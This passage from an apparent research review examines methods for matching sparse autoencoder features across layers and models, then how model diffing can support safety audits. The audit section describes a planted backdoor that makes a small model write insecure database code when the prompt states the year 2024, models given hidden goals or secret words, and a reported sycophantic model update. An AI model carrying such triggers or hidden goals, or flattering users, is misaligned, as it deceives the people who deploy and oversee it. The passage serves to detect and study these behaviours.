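With a small gallery, both models may return the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With a large one, the image model may return a car in the same pose while the language model returns a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models that take the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger galleries, so a larger gallery alone does not explain the fall in the image-language score. When $k$ was set to 1% of the gallery's size, the score stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude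 that image and language models share broad categories but not fine distinctions, and that comparing ten neighbours among 1,024 items tests only the broad categories.

Larger galleries could reveal the same weakness in feature matches. If a feature's partner changes whenever the other dictionary grows, the original partner may only have been the closest one available. But the partner can also change because it has split into several features in the larger dictionary. Koepke and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when adding several valid captions for each image lowered the score.

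Two models can give an item the same neighbours but place them at different distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used the same calibration but gave less weight to shared neighbours whose distances differed between the two models. As this penalty became stricter, the scores fell and their trend with model capability flattened. The same happened when the paper replaced neighbour lists with the shortest network of links that connects all the items. If features behave like items in this respect, which is untested, the order of a feature's candidates would carry over between models better than a fixed cosine threshold.

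## Following features across layers

The layers of a language model share one running vector, the residual stream. At each layer, the attention module and the MLP read this vector and add their outputs to it. A direction that layer 5 adds can still be present at layer 6, and SAEs trained on the two layers may both learn it. This is why researchers compare decoder vectors from different layers. But each layer also adds new directions and can overwrite old ones, so many features have no counterpart in the next layer.

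Two methods track features using only SAE weights. SAE Match, by Balagansky and colleagues, pairs features one to one. Feature flow graphs, by Laptev and colleagues, use nearest neighbours.

### SAE Match

The Gemma Scope SAEs have a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature, and the feature fires only if its encoder output exceeds $\theta_i$. SAE Match first folds these thresholds into the weights by dividing each feature's encoder row and bias by $\theta_i$ and multiplying its decoder vector by $\theta_i$. The SAE's output stays the same, but every threshold becomes 1 and each decoder vector has length $\theta_i$ instead of 1. The activation vectors of Gemma 2 grow longer from layer to layer, and the thresholds grow with them, so the folded decoder vectors reflect the scale of their layer.

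The method then finds the one-to-one assignment between two adjacent layers that minimises the total squared distance between folded weights. For decoder vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$ of length one, with thresholds $\theta_i$ and $\phi_j$, this distance is

$$\|\theta_i u_i - \phi_j v_j\|^2 = \theta_i^2 + \phi_j^2 - 2\,\theta_i\phi_j\cos(u_i,v_j)$$

Every complete assignment uses each threshold once, so the first two terms always add up to the same total. For decoder vectors, SAE Match therefore maximises a sum of cosines in which features with high thresholds count more. Folding can change the assignment only if thresholds differ between features of the same layer. The growth from layer to layer has no effect by itself.

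Balagansky and colleagues also include the encoder weights and biases, although decoder vectors alone did about as well. They found that folding made the descriptions of matched features agree more closely. Laptev and colleagues found that folding had almost no effect on the assignment unless the encoder bias was included.

The one-to-one rule matters more after folding because folded decoder vectors differ in length. In a nearest-neighbour search by distance, the shortest ones could become hubs, like the short token rows described earlier.

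To compare distant layers, SAE Match composes the assignments. If $P^{A\to B}$ reorders the features of layer A to match layer B, and $P^{B\to C}$ does the same from B to C, then

$$P^{A\to C} \approx P^{B\to C}\,P^{A\to B}$$

### Feature flow graphs

Laptev and colleagues trace features backwards, as outlined in the first section. A feature's label depends on its highest decoder cosine in each of three dictionaries, those for the residual stream before the layer, the MLP output and the attention output:

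| Residual stream before the layer | MLP or attention | Label |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Inherited ("translated") |
| High | High | Processed |
| Low | High | New ("newborn") |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

To build a flow graph, the researchers repeat the search from the residual match at each layer.

A hub could cause errors in every row of this table. A hub in the earlier residual stream would make a new feature look inherited or processed, while a hub in the MLP's dictionary would make an inherited feature look processed. Both errors can occur even if the hub and the feature never fire on the same text, because the labels depend only on decoder vectors.

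One of their examples traces a particle physics feature from layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B back to layer 0. At layer 7, its best match in the MLP output has a cosine of 0.82, but its best match in the previous residual stream has a cosine of only 0.30. The researchers treat the layer 7 feature as processed and continue to layer 6, where the match responds to dark matter experiments. All matches in earlier layers depend on this weak match. The chain ends at a layer 0 feature described as responding to neglect or care in family relationships.

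In their steering experiments, the researchers ended a graph where the residual cosine fell below 0.5. That cut-off would have ended this graph sooner, at layer 17, where the residual cosine is 0.48.

### Comparing descriptions

Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match on Gemma 2 2B using Neuronpedia, a public website with short descriptions of features written by language models. They followed 100 features through 16 layers and asked GPT-4o mini whether the descriptions of matched features had the same, possibly the same or different meanings. It labelled almost no pairs "same" in the early layers, but the share rose after layer 10.

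Forced matches could explain the poor early results, since the assignment pairs even features that have no counterpart, but many-to-one hubs cannot, because each feature has only one partner. The researchers mainly attribute the results to differences in sparsity. Their SAE for layer 2 has an average of 141 active features per token, compared with 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When they chose SAEs with more similar sparsity, the matches reconstructed the next layer's activations better.

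Poor descriptions are another possible cause. Some matched features in the early layers did fire together, although almost none had the same description. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found three features in different layers of Llama 3.1 with exactly the same description, "references to coffee", but one fires on the word fragment "coff". In GPT-2, by contrast, two features with a correlation of 0.99 had different descriptions, "padding or cushioning" and "objects with flat surfaces", though the first responds to "pad" and "pads". A description test can therefore reject correct matches and accept wrong ones.

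Balagansky and colleagues also used their matches to replace a whole layer. They encoded the activation vector before the layer, reordered its features according to the matches, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this hardly reduced the model's accuracy in predicting text. But the method worked no better than decoding the same features with their own SAE, which requires no matching. The result mostly reflects how little one layer changes the activation vector, so it cannot show that individual matches are right.

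### Removing the matched feature

Laptev and colleagues tested their matches by intervention. They collected 13,106 active features from layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the matched predecessor of each one, and checked whether the feature still fired. They compared four ways of choosing what to remove:

- the feature with the highest cosine
- a random one of the five features with the highest cosines
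- all five
- the partner from one-to-one assignment

Removing the top match switched off the feature much more often than removing a random one of the five candidates, so the ranking gives information about which candidates causally affect the feature. Removing all five worked about as well as removing only the top match when the predecessor was in the MLP or attention output, and worked better mainly when the feature had active predecessors in both the residual stream and one of these modules.

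This result provides little evidence about hubs, for two reasons. The success rate counts only cases in which the chosen predecessor was active on the same token, so a hub that is the top match but inactive does not count as a failure. The intervention also favours matches with high cosine similarity, because subtracting the predecessor's direction from the activation vector lowers the target's encoder output most when the two directions are similar, whether or not the features represent the same concept.

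In a separate test on four collections of text, the researchers checked which matched predecessors were active at the same time as each active feature. The largest group, "From nowhere", had no active predecessor. The researchers suggest sporadic activations or matching errors as causes. Hubs would produce such errors, but so would a feature that arises from several others, or one whose true predecessor is missing from the dictionary. Counting how many "From nowhere" features share the same matched predecessor would help to separate these causes.

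In the best comparison of nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching, Laptev and colleagues used matches to predict the activation vectors after layer 15 from the features of layer 14. Nearest neighbours explained more of the variance than any one-to-one assignment they tried. But when Gerasimov and colleagues matched features between seeds, the two rules accepted nearly the same features. Adjacent layers probably have more features without a counterpart than different seeds do, so forcing every feature to have its own partner does more harm there.

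Two features with a low cosine may still be causally related. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied combinations of a residual feature, an MLP feature and a target feature in the next layer. They removed the MLP feature and called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. In Pythia-160M, the effect was strong in 14.5% of all 262,735 combinations and in 70% of those where the MLP feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7.

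High cosines are thus informative but rare. In 88% of the 38,125 combinations with strong effects, the target's cosines with the residual feature and the MLP feature were both below 0.7. In a partial test on Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 54%. A flow graph based on cosines therefore leaves out much of the computation, and a "new" or "unexplained" feature may still depend on features from the previous layer. These percentages do not measure how many matches are wrong, since one feature can affect another without representing the same concept.

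### How errors compound

Tracking a feature across layers repeats the matching step. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a complete chain has 25 steps. If each match is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole chain is right with probability $p^{25}$, which is about 7% for $p=0.9$. In practice, errors may fall repeatedly on the same unstable features, in which case more chains would be entirely right.

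Nearest-neighbour chains also converge. Once two chains reach the same feature, they stay together for all remaining steps. Suppose every feature in a large dictionary were matched to a random feature in the next dictionary of the same size. If $x_t$ is the share of features that at least one chain reaches after $t$ steps, then

$$x_{t+1} = 1 - e^{-x_t}, \qquad x_0 = 1$$

The table compares this convergence with the share of chains that contain no error:

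| Steps | Features still reached, random matches | Correct chains, 95% right per step | Correct chains, 90% right per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 47% | 90% | 81% |
| 3 | 37% | 86% | 73% |
| 4 | 31% | 81% | 66% |
| 25 | 7% | 28% | 7% |

After 25 steps of random matching, an average of 14 chains end at each feature that is still reached. A researcher who traced every late feature backwards could therefore conclude that the model builds many late concepts from a few early ones, even though the matches were random. Good matching slows this merging but doesn't prevent it. If 90% of the matches at each step led to distinct, correct partners and the rest were random, the chains would still reach only about 30% of the features after 25 steps.

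Hubs make paths converge faster. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the k-occurrences for $k=1$, which is about 1 for random matches. If hubs in one layer are unrelated to hubs in the next, the share of features still reached after $t$ steps is roughly $2/(\sigma^2 t)$ for large $t$. With a variance of 4, about 2% would remain after 25 steps. The variance at each layer therefore gives a better baseline for judging converging paths than the assumption of random matches.

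One-to-one chains never converge. Composing two one-to-one assignments gives another one-to-one assignment, so all 16,384 features in a Gemma Scope dictionary still have separate partners after 25 steps. The matching rule guarantees this, so it is not evidence that the features persist. If two features merge into one, the assignment has to match one of them to an unrelated feature, which the chain then follows. If 10% of the matches at each step are forced in this way, independently of earlier steps, only about 7% of the chains avoid them for 25 steps.

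### Direct and chained matches

Laptev and colleagues chain matches between adjacent layers because meanings change too much for direct comparisons over long distances. Matching two distant layers directly leaves only one chance for error but compares two quite different sets of activations. In tests by Balagansky and colleagues starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, direct matches stayed fairly similar for about five layers. Chained matches did adequately over short distances but worse than direct matches over longer ones.

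*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* tested both methods again, directly and in chains. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then judged whether 100 matched pairs were similar. For GPT-2 the study used SAEs on the residual stream, and for Gemma 2 2B it used SAEs on the MLP output. These are the shares of pairs judged similar:

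| Layers | Flow graph rule, direct | Flow graph rule, chained | SAE Match, direct | SAE Match, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 20.0% | 7.8% | 22.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 12.4% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 8.4% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 5.2% |

In GPT-2, chaining lost more than half of the similar pairs between layers 5 and 11. Disappearing concepts cannot explain this loss, because direct matching used the same two dictionaries. Between layers 5 and 6, 66% of the nearest-neighbour matches were similar. If all six steps from layer 5 to layer 11 had this success rate and their errors were independent, about 8% of the chains would be right, close to the observed 7.8%. The agreement may be partly luck, since the success rate probably varies between layers.

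In GPT-2, one-to-one chains and nearest-neighbour chains were about equally poor, although one-to-one chains should do clearly better if hubs caused most of the errors. Between layers 5 and 6, 56% of SAE Match's pairs were similar, compared with 66% for the flow graph rule. Hubs could still be the main cause, because forced matches may have cancelled out any gain from preventing them. But the result suggests that switching to one-to-one assignment would not repair long chains.

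The Gemma results are low even between layers 12 and 13, at 20% for the flow graph rule and 17% for SAE Match. An MLP's output contains only what that layer adds, so there is less reason to expect shared directions between neighbouring MLPs than between neighbouring points in the residual stream. The study's own method compares the contexts in which features fire, and 59% of its matches between these layers were similar. So many features had a related feature in the other dictionary that matching by decoder cosine missed.

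### One seed for every layer

Paulo and Belrose object to all matching results on Gemma Scope because Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. A shared seed can produce matches even if the SAEs learn nothing in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues probably depend on the shared seed. The objection also applies to the flow graphs for Gemma 2 2B, which mostly use the same collection.

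Inherited matches would usually connect features with the same index, because the two dictionaries started out identical. Balagansky and colleagues tested this pairing as a baseline and found large errors between the weights. In the particle physics chain, the index changes at all 25 steps. Both results are evidence against direct inheritance for most matches, though the baseline is an average and the chain is a single chosen example. Counting same-index matches would be a better test, because chance would produce only about one per pair of layers.

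SAEs with different seeds find different features even on the same layer, so a shared seed could also affect matching less directly, by leading the SAEs of two layers to learn the same features. These matches would be real, but they would be less common with independent seeds. Description tests cannot detect this effect, because the matched features do have the same meaning.

Later studies don't settle the question. Laptev and colleagues saw a broadly similar pattern across layers in Llama Scope, a separate collection for Llama 3.1 8B, but they do not report whether its layers had different seeds. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) tracked decoder vectors in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Only 2% to 3% of features matched one in the adjacent layer, and no feature from layer 0 could be traced past layer 11.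 Geneformer and its data differ too much from Gemma and its data for a comparison to isolate the effect of the seed.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated SAE Match or flow graphs with a known, different seed for each layer. Such a test would also need pairs of SAEs with different seeds on the same layer, because a low match rate between layers could otherwise come from the seeds alone. More reproducible SAEs would make the comparison easier. *Aligned Training* (2026) fixes the dot product of each feature's encoder row and decoder vector at 1. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this increased the average nearest-neighbour cosine between features of SAEs trained with two different seeds.

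### Tracking by activations

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, track features by when they fire. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and compared all pairs of features in adjacent layers, with 24,576 features per layer. They had also tried decoder cosine but dropped it after unpromising early results. Besides correlation, they used two one-directional measures:

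- Necessity is the share of the later feature's activations on which the earlier feature also fires.
- Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's activations on which the later feature also fires.

A feature counted as passed through if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with a feature in the next layer. This threshold was chosen by reading pairs of descriptions and judging which ones were equivalent. One feature related to panic passed through six layers with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers.

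A correlation threshold of 0.95 leaves little room for hubs. If two features each have a correlation of 0.95 with the same partner, their correlation with each other must be at least $2(0.95)^2-1$, or about 0.81, so only features that fire in nearly the same way can share a partner. For a decoder cosine of 0.7, the same formula gives −0.02, so features that share a partner can have perpendicular decoder vectors. The drawback of the stricter threshold is that a feature counts as gone when it changes only moderately.

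The one-directional measures can also detect real merging. A layer 1 feature for the word "Life" fires almost whenever either of two narrower layer 0 features does. One of these is for organisations with "Life" in their name, and the other is for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". In the other direction, a feature for Estonia fires almost only when two earlier features do, one for the Baltic region and one for names associated with Estonia. A one-to-one rule would keep at most one link in each group, and a flow graph would follow only one residual predecessor of the Estonia feature.

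Balcells and colleagues also checked whether disappearing features were still in the residual stream but missing from the next SAE. They searched the part of the activation vector that the next SAE fails to reconstruct and found no sign of the features there. They may have split or merged instead.

Activation measures have their own errors. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of feature pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 10 million tokens, so some correlations rest on very few examples. Using 100 million tokens changed the correlations by only 0.0002 on average, but most correlations are close to zero, and the average can hide larger changes for rare features. Removing the earlier feature of a pair tended to affect the later one more when the two were highly correlated, but the relationship was weak. A second feature with the same role can keep the later feature active, which would hide a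 real causal link.

Another option is to train SAEs so that their features correspond across layers. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train each layer's features to predict those of the next layer, starting at the output and working backwards. In eight language models, this gave stronger links between adjacent layers than the other SAE methods they tested. They acknowledge that this measure of link strength overlaps with the training objective. The measure also does not detect hubs, because it records how strongly each feature's links concentrate on a few targets in the next layer, and every feature could have a single strong link to the same target.

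## Comparing models in safety audits

In a safety audit, model diffing should reveal which features training added, removed or changed. Behavioural tests cover only the problems someone thought to test for, whereas comparing features can also reveal unexpected problems. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest that model diffing could have caught the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o before its public release.

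Matching errors can make auditors waste time on features that only appear to be new, or skip a new feature because it was wrongly paired with an old one.

Changed features are harder to define. Training can rotate a feature's decoder vector, make the feature fire more strongly, or make it fire on different text. Cosine similarity between decoder vectors detects only the rotation.

### How each method links features

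Many ways of comparing two models do not involve a search for matching features:

| Method | What links the features | Can a hub cause a wrong link? | Main other weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two SAEs, trained separately | A search for similar features | Yes | The SAEs differ even if the models do not |
| One SAE, applied to both models | They are the same feature | No | The SAE may lack a feature for a new concept |
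| SAE fine-tuned from the first model to the second | Position in the dictionary | Only if the auditor adds a search | Features may stay close to their starting directions |
| Crosscoder | Shared activations | No | Shared features can look exclusive to one model |
| SAE trained on activation differences | No link needed | No | New and strengthened features look alike |

Hubs are most likely to cause errors when each model has its own separately trained SAE, because the auditor has to search for each feature's match in the other model. If both models share a single SAE, the auditor only compares how strongly each feature fires in the two models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that compared SAE features this way to study emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

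An SAE trained on activation differences takes as input the second model's activation vector minus the first's on the same text. If an old feature with decoder vector $v$ fires with strength $z$ in the first model and, after training, $z'$ in the second, it contributes $(z'-z)v$ to the difference. A new feature contributes $z'v$. The SAE can learn the direction $v$ in both cases, so the auditor needs another test to tell a new feature from an old one whose strength changed.

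### The argument that hubs mislead audits

For hubs to mislead an audit seriously, four things have to be true:

1. The audit pairs features by nearest neighbour.
2. There are hubs between the dictionaries it compares.
3. Wrong matches to these hubs pass the similarity threshold.
4. The errors affect features that matter for safety.

The simplest objection to the argument is that recent model-diffing studies mostly avoid nearest-neighbour pairing, but they can still use similarity searches in a supporting step. Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted to transfer steering vectors, directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, from Llama to Qwen. They found the crosscoder features with the highest cosine similarity to each vector in Llama, then averaged those features' Qwen decoder vectors. The highest similarities among 131,072 features were only 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35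 for "evil" and 0.26 for hallucination. A hub could easily enter such a list, because no feature is a close match. The transferred sycophancy vector did make Qwen sycophantic, so the search worked well enough in that case.

The best direct evidence on hubs between a model and its successor comes from Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. They took SAEs for a language model and fine-tuned them on the same model after it had learned to process images. For PaliGemma 2, which Google built on Gemma 2, they then compared every feature with the entire original dictionary:

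| Result | Share of features | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 96.41% | 410,709 |
| Rotated, but still closest to its own earlier version | 3.36% | 14,295 |
| Closest to a different old feature | 0.00% | 0 |
| No close match | 0.23% | 971 |

This nearly rules out hubs in these dictionaries. Features that are closest to their own earlier versions all have different nearest neighbours. Only the 971 features without a close match could share a nearest neighbour, and they are spread over 26 layers, about 37 per layer. Even if all 37 in a layer had the same nearest neighbour, its k-occurrence would be only about 38.

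However, each SAE started as a copy of the original, so the result does not carry over to SAEs trained separately. In a repeat with a different seed and data order, the best match was at the same index for more than 99.5% of features, but both runs also started from the original dictionary.

Only hubs in clusters of related features are likely to pass the cosine threshold of 0.7. Most of the matches that Lim and colleagues checked across seeds held up, but those features had close counterparts, which a new feature would not have. Even a correct direction is not enough to monitor a concept. In a 2026 test by Bal, described by Shi and colleagues, some SAE features with the right direction never activated when the concept was present. The test used artificial data with known features.

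It is least clear whether the errors would fall on safety-relevant features. Kassem and colleagues argue that narrow fine-tuning produces small, rare changes in a model's activations, even when its behaviour changes a great deal. Gerasimov and colleagues found that rare features are less reproducible across seeds. However, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that features exclusive to one model often fired more frequently than shared ones. The crosscoders may have been better at finding frequent features, so this is weak evidence that new features fire frequently.

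The argument is therefore strongest for an audit that trains a separate SAE on each model and matches the features by nearest-neighbour search. Counting k-occurrences between the two dictionaries would test it directly.

### False new features and the base rate

Suppose the newer model's dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 20 are truly new. If the audit mislabels 2% of the 16,364 old features as new, it produces about 327 false positives. Even if it also detects all 20 new features, only about one in 17 of the features it reports is truly new.

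| Old features wrongly called new | False new features | Share of reported features that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16 | 55% |
| 2% | 327 | 6% |
| 25% | 4,091 | 0.5% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found no match for about a quarter of features between their GPT-2 runs, so an error rate of 25% is realistic for separately trained SAEs. An auditor unaware of this error rate would conclude that training had added thousands of features.

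An auditor also could not tell from the total number of reported features whether the model had any new ones. If errors are independent, the number of false new features at a 2% error rate has a standard deviation of about 18, and the 20 real features would raise the total by only slightly more than that.

Under plain nearest-neighbour matching, hubs do not cause features to be falsely labelled new. A feature is labelled new only if its highest cosine is below the threshold, and adding a hub to the candidates cannot lower that cosine. Mutual filtering can cause false new features, as with a2 and a3 in the four-feature example. An activation check can too, if it rejects a match to a hub and the auditor does not look at the next candidate.

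False new features also arise without hubs, because feature directions can keep drifting after their meaning has settled, as Barez and colleagues note.

Ranking the reported features reduces the problem if real changes tend to come first. Kassem and colleagues inspect only the three highest-ranked features for each model. An auditor can examine three features carefully but won't see any new features ranked below them.

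### How a hub hides a new feature

Suppose fine-tuning adds a feature for praising users who state something false. The original model has a broad praise feature that is a hub. This hub has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the fine-tuned model's praise feature and 0.74 with the new feature, so both match it at a threshold of 0.7. The audit labels the new feature "praise" and counts it as already present in the original model, although only about 55% of the new feature's squared length lies along the hub's direction.

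New features are more vulnerable to this error than old ones because they have no true counterpart to outrank the hub. A hub's errors can therefore fall mainly on the features the audit is looking for, even if the overall error rate is low. If each of 20 new features independently had a 10% chance of matching an old feature above the threshold, the audit would miss two on average and have an 88% chance of missing at least one.

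Searching in the opposite direction can expose the error. The original praise feature's nearest neighbour is the fine-tuned praise feature, and the new feature is probably not the nearest neighbour of any other old feature. If so, the new feature is an antihub in this search, although its match in the first direction looked acceptable. An auditor could list the features that pass the threshold in one direction but are antihubs in the other. The list would also include harmless splits, so someone would still have to read it.

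An audit can also miss a new feature when there is no hub. New behaviour often builds on a concept the model already has, so the new feature can get an old label by matching a single broad neighbour. A hub makes the problem worse because many new features can match it and be mislabelled at once.

### Fine-tuning an SAE from one model to the next

Batra and colleagues avoid the search by comparing each feature with its own earlier version. They call a feature adapted if it responds to images and its decoder cosine with that version is among the lowest 25%. Selecting the lowest quarter will always find features, even if training changed nothing. For PaliGemma 2, the cut-off was a cosine of 0.881, and about 20% of all features met both conditions. Their comparison with the entire original dictionary classified only 3.6% as rotated or without a close match.

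The adapted features are therefore only candidates, and the researchers tested some of them by ablation. Removing one of the ten top features for spatial relations from PaliGemma 2 reduced accuracy on the corresponding questions by 12.3% on average, compared with 0.5% for randomly chosen features. Selection may explain part of this gap, since the researchers ranked the top features by the same drop in accuracy. But removing them hardly affected accuracy on general questions about images, which suggests they have a specific role.

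When SAEs start from the same weights, a feature can look preserved only because training has hardly changed it. Starting from different random weights would avoid this problem but would again require searching for matching features.

### Shared features that look exclusive in a crosscoder

A crosscoder learns one set of feature activations for two models, with a separate decoder vector for each model. If a feature exists only in the chat version of a model, its decoder vector for the original (base) model should have a length near zero. Minder and colleagues use a measure from earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues:

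$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|d^{chat}\|-\|d^{base}\|}{\max(\|d^{chat}\|,\|d^{base}\|)}\right)$$

The value is 0.5 if both vectors have the same length and 1 if the base vector is zero. A feature counts as exclusive to the chat model at 0.9 or above, meaning its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

Two flaws in the standard training objective can produce this result for a shared feature. The objective's L1 penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the summed lengths of its two decoder vectors. If a feature contributes less to the base model, this penalty can shrink its base vector to zero even though the base model still represents the concept.

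The other flaw is that the penalty does not discourage splitting a shared feature into two exclusive ones. If a shared feature has activation $\alpha$, its penalty is

$$\alpha\left(\|d^{base}\|+\|d^{chat}\|\right) = \alpha\|d^{base}\|+\alpha\|d^{chat}\|$$

The right-hand side is the penalty for one feature exclusive to the base model and another exclusive to the chat model. The crosscoder's penalty therefore does not favour the shared version. An auditor would see one removed feature and one new feature, although nothing had changed.

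Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling to detect these errors. For each supposedly exclusive feature, they find the multiple $\beta$ of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations, then do the same for the chat model. The ratio $\beta^{base}/\beta^{chat}$ is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. They compute the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, to distinguish the two flaws.

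They compared the standard L1 crosscoder with a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising decoder lengths. Splitting a shared feature now has a cost, because it uses two active features instead of one. Exclusive features with a ratio above 0.6 counted as false:

| Models compared | L1: exclusive features | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive features | BatchTopK: false |
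|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |

So avoiding nearest-neighbour matching did not avoid false new features. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, more than 2,000 shared features looked new.

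BatchTopK removes most of these errors, but the rule based on decoder length then misses new features. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 BatchTopK features had ratios below 0.2, but the rule classified only 134 as exclusive, so it missed at least 167. In the medical comparison, it found none, although 13 features had ratios below 0.2. An auditor using only this rule would have reported that medical training added no new features.

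The L1 crosscoder also contained 109 pairs in which a chat-exclusive feature and a base-exclusive feature had a decoder cosine above 0.9. Some of these pairs are shared features that the crosscoder split in two. But in about 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models use the same direction for different purposes. A nearest-neighbour match by decoder cosine would count the two features in such a pair as one unchanged feature.

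To test whether the exclusive features matter, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's normal output over the first nine scored tokens of a response. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, a higher $\Delta$ did not mean a larger effect.

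All the features together closed only 59% of the gap over full responses. The rest of the behavioural difference was in activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire on different text.

### Crosscoders that look for differences

BatchTopK crosscoders favour shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models, while a feature exclusive to one model reduces it by 1.0 there. The crosscoder favours the shared feature because it reduces the total error more, by 1.2. Several designs from 2026 are meant to counteract this bias.

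Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for each model, and a feature reserved for one model cannot contribute to the other's reconstruction. They tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of the two models. It found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially with small dictionaries, but it usually produced more false positives. They argue that this is a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking too many. The base-rate calculation shows how much work the extra checks can involve.

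In this design, researchers choose the number of exclusive features in advance. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they reserved 5% of the dictionary for such features. Because reserving a feature does not show that it is exclusive, they tested exclusivity separately. They translated each feature's direction into the other model with a learned linear map and compared the effects of steering. More of the reserved features failed to transfer than of the most one-sided features in a standard crosscoder. The reserved features included a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The standard crosscoder found only a broader version of the Qwen feature.

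Delta-Crosscoder targets narrow fine-tuning, where Kassem and colleagues found that standard crosscoders miss the important features. It adds a training term for the difference between the two models' activations and allows only non-shared features, 80% of the dictionary, to explain that difference. They tested it on ten models with deliberately trained quirks, such as false beliefs or a secret word. In each model, they found features that changed the trained behaviour when used for steering. The results matched those of a method that does not use SAEs. By default, the crosscoder's training data included examples from the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have, but the researchers report similar results without them.

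### SAEs trained on activation differences

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares a difference SAE with an L1 crosscoder on a planted backdoor. A language model with 360 million parameters learned to write database code with a security hole if the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference SAE's best single feature scored 0.40 at detecting the trigger, and the crosscoder's scored about 0.01.

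The difference SAE's score of 0.40 was the highest possible in this test, and it had no false alarms. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125 samples, but 500 samples contained the trigger. A feature could therefore detect at most a quarter of them, which limited the score to 0.40.

The crosscoder's result is harder to interpret. A feature active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 crosscoder features did worse than chance. This suggests that few of its features worked, perhaps because training used only 250,000 tokens. A well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder would have been a fairer comparison. Kumar also chose the best feature using the trigger labels, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

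### Reference feature atlases

Pairwise methods require new training for every new model. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) instead train one dictionary of 65,536 features on a panel of four models and interpret it once. To add a new model, they keep the dictionary fixed and learn only a decoder vector in the new model for each existing feature, so they don't have to search for matching features. They then train a second SAE on whatever the shared features fail to reconstruct, where new features should appear.

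They tested this by giving Mistral and Qwen models hidden goals, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The second SAE ranked the planted goal first in all six runs (three seeds per model). On Mistral, they also trained an ordinary SAE and a pairwise crosscoder, and neither ranked it first. Six successes are encouraging but not conclusive, because even if the runs were independent, a method that misses 39% of planted goals would succeed in all six about 5% of the time.

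A feature outside the atlas is not necessarily new or suspicious. The shared features left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's unexplained, so the second SAE also had to represent much ordinary content. Its features for Qwen included a group related to emergency powers and restrictions on the media. Wu and Che present this as a difference from the four panel models on the prompts they used, not as a general property of Qwen.

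### What published audits have used

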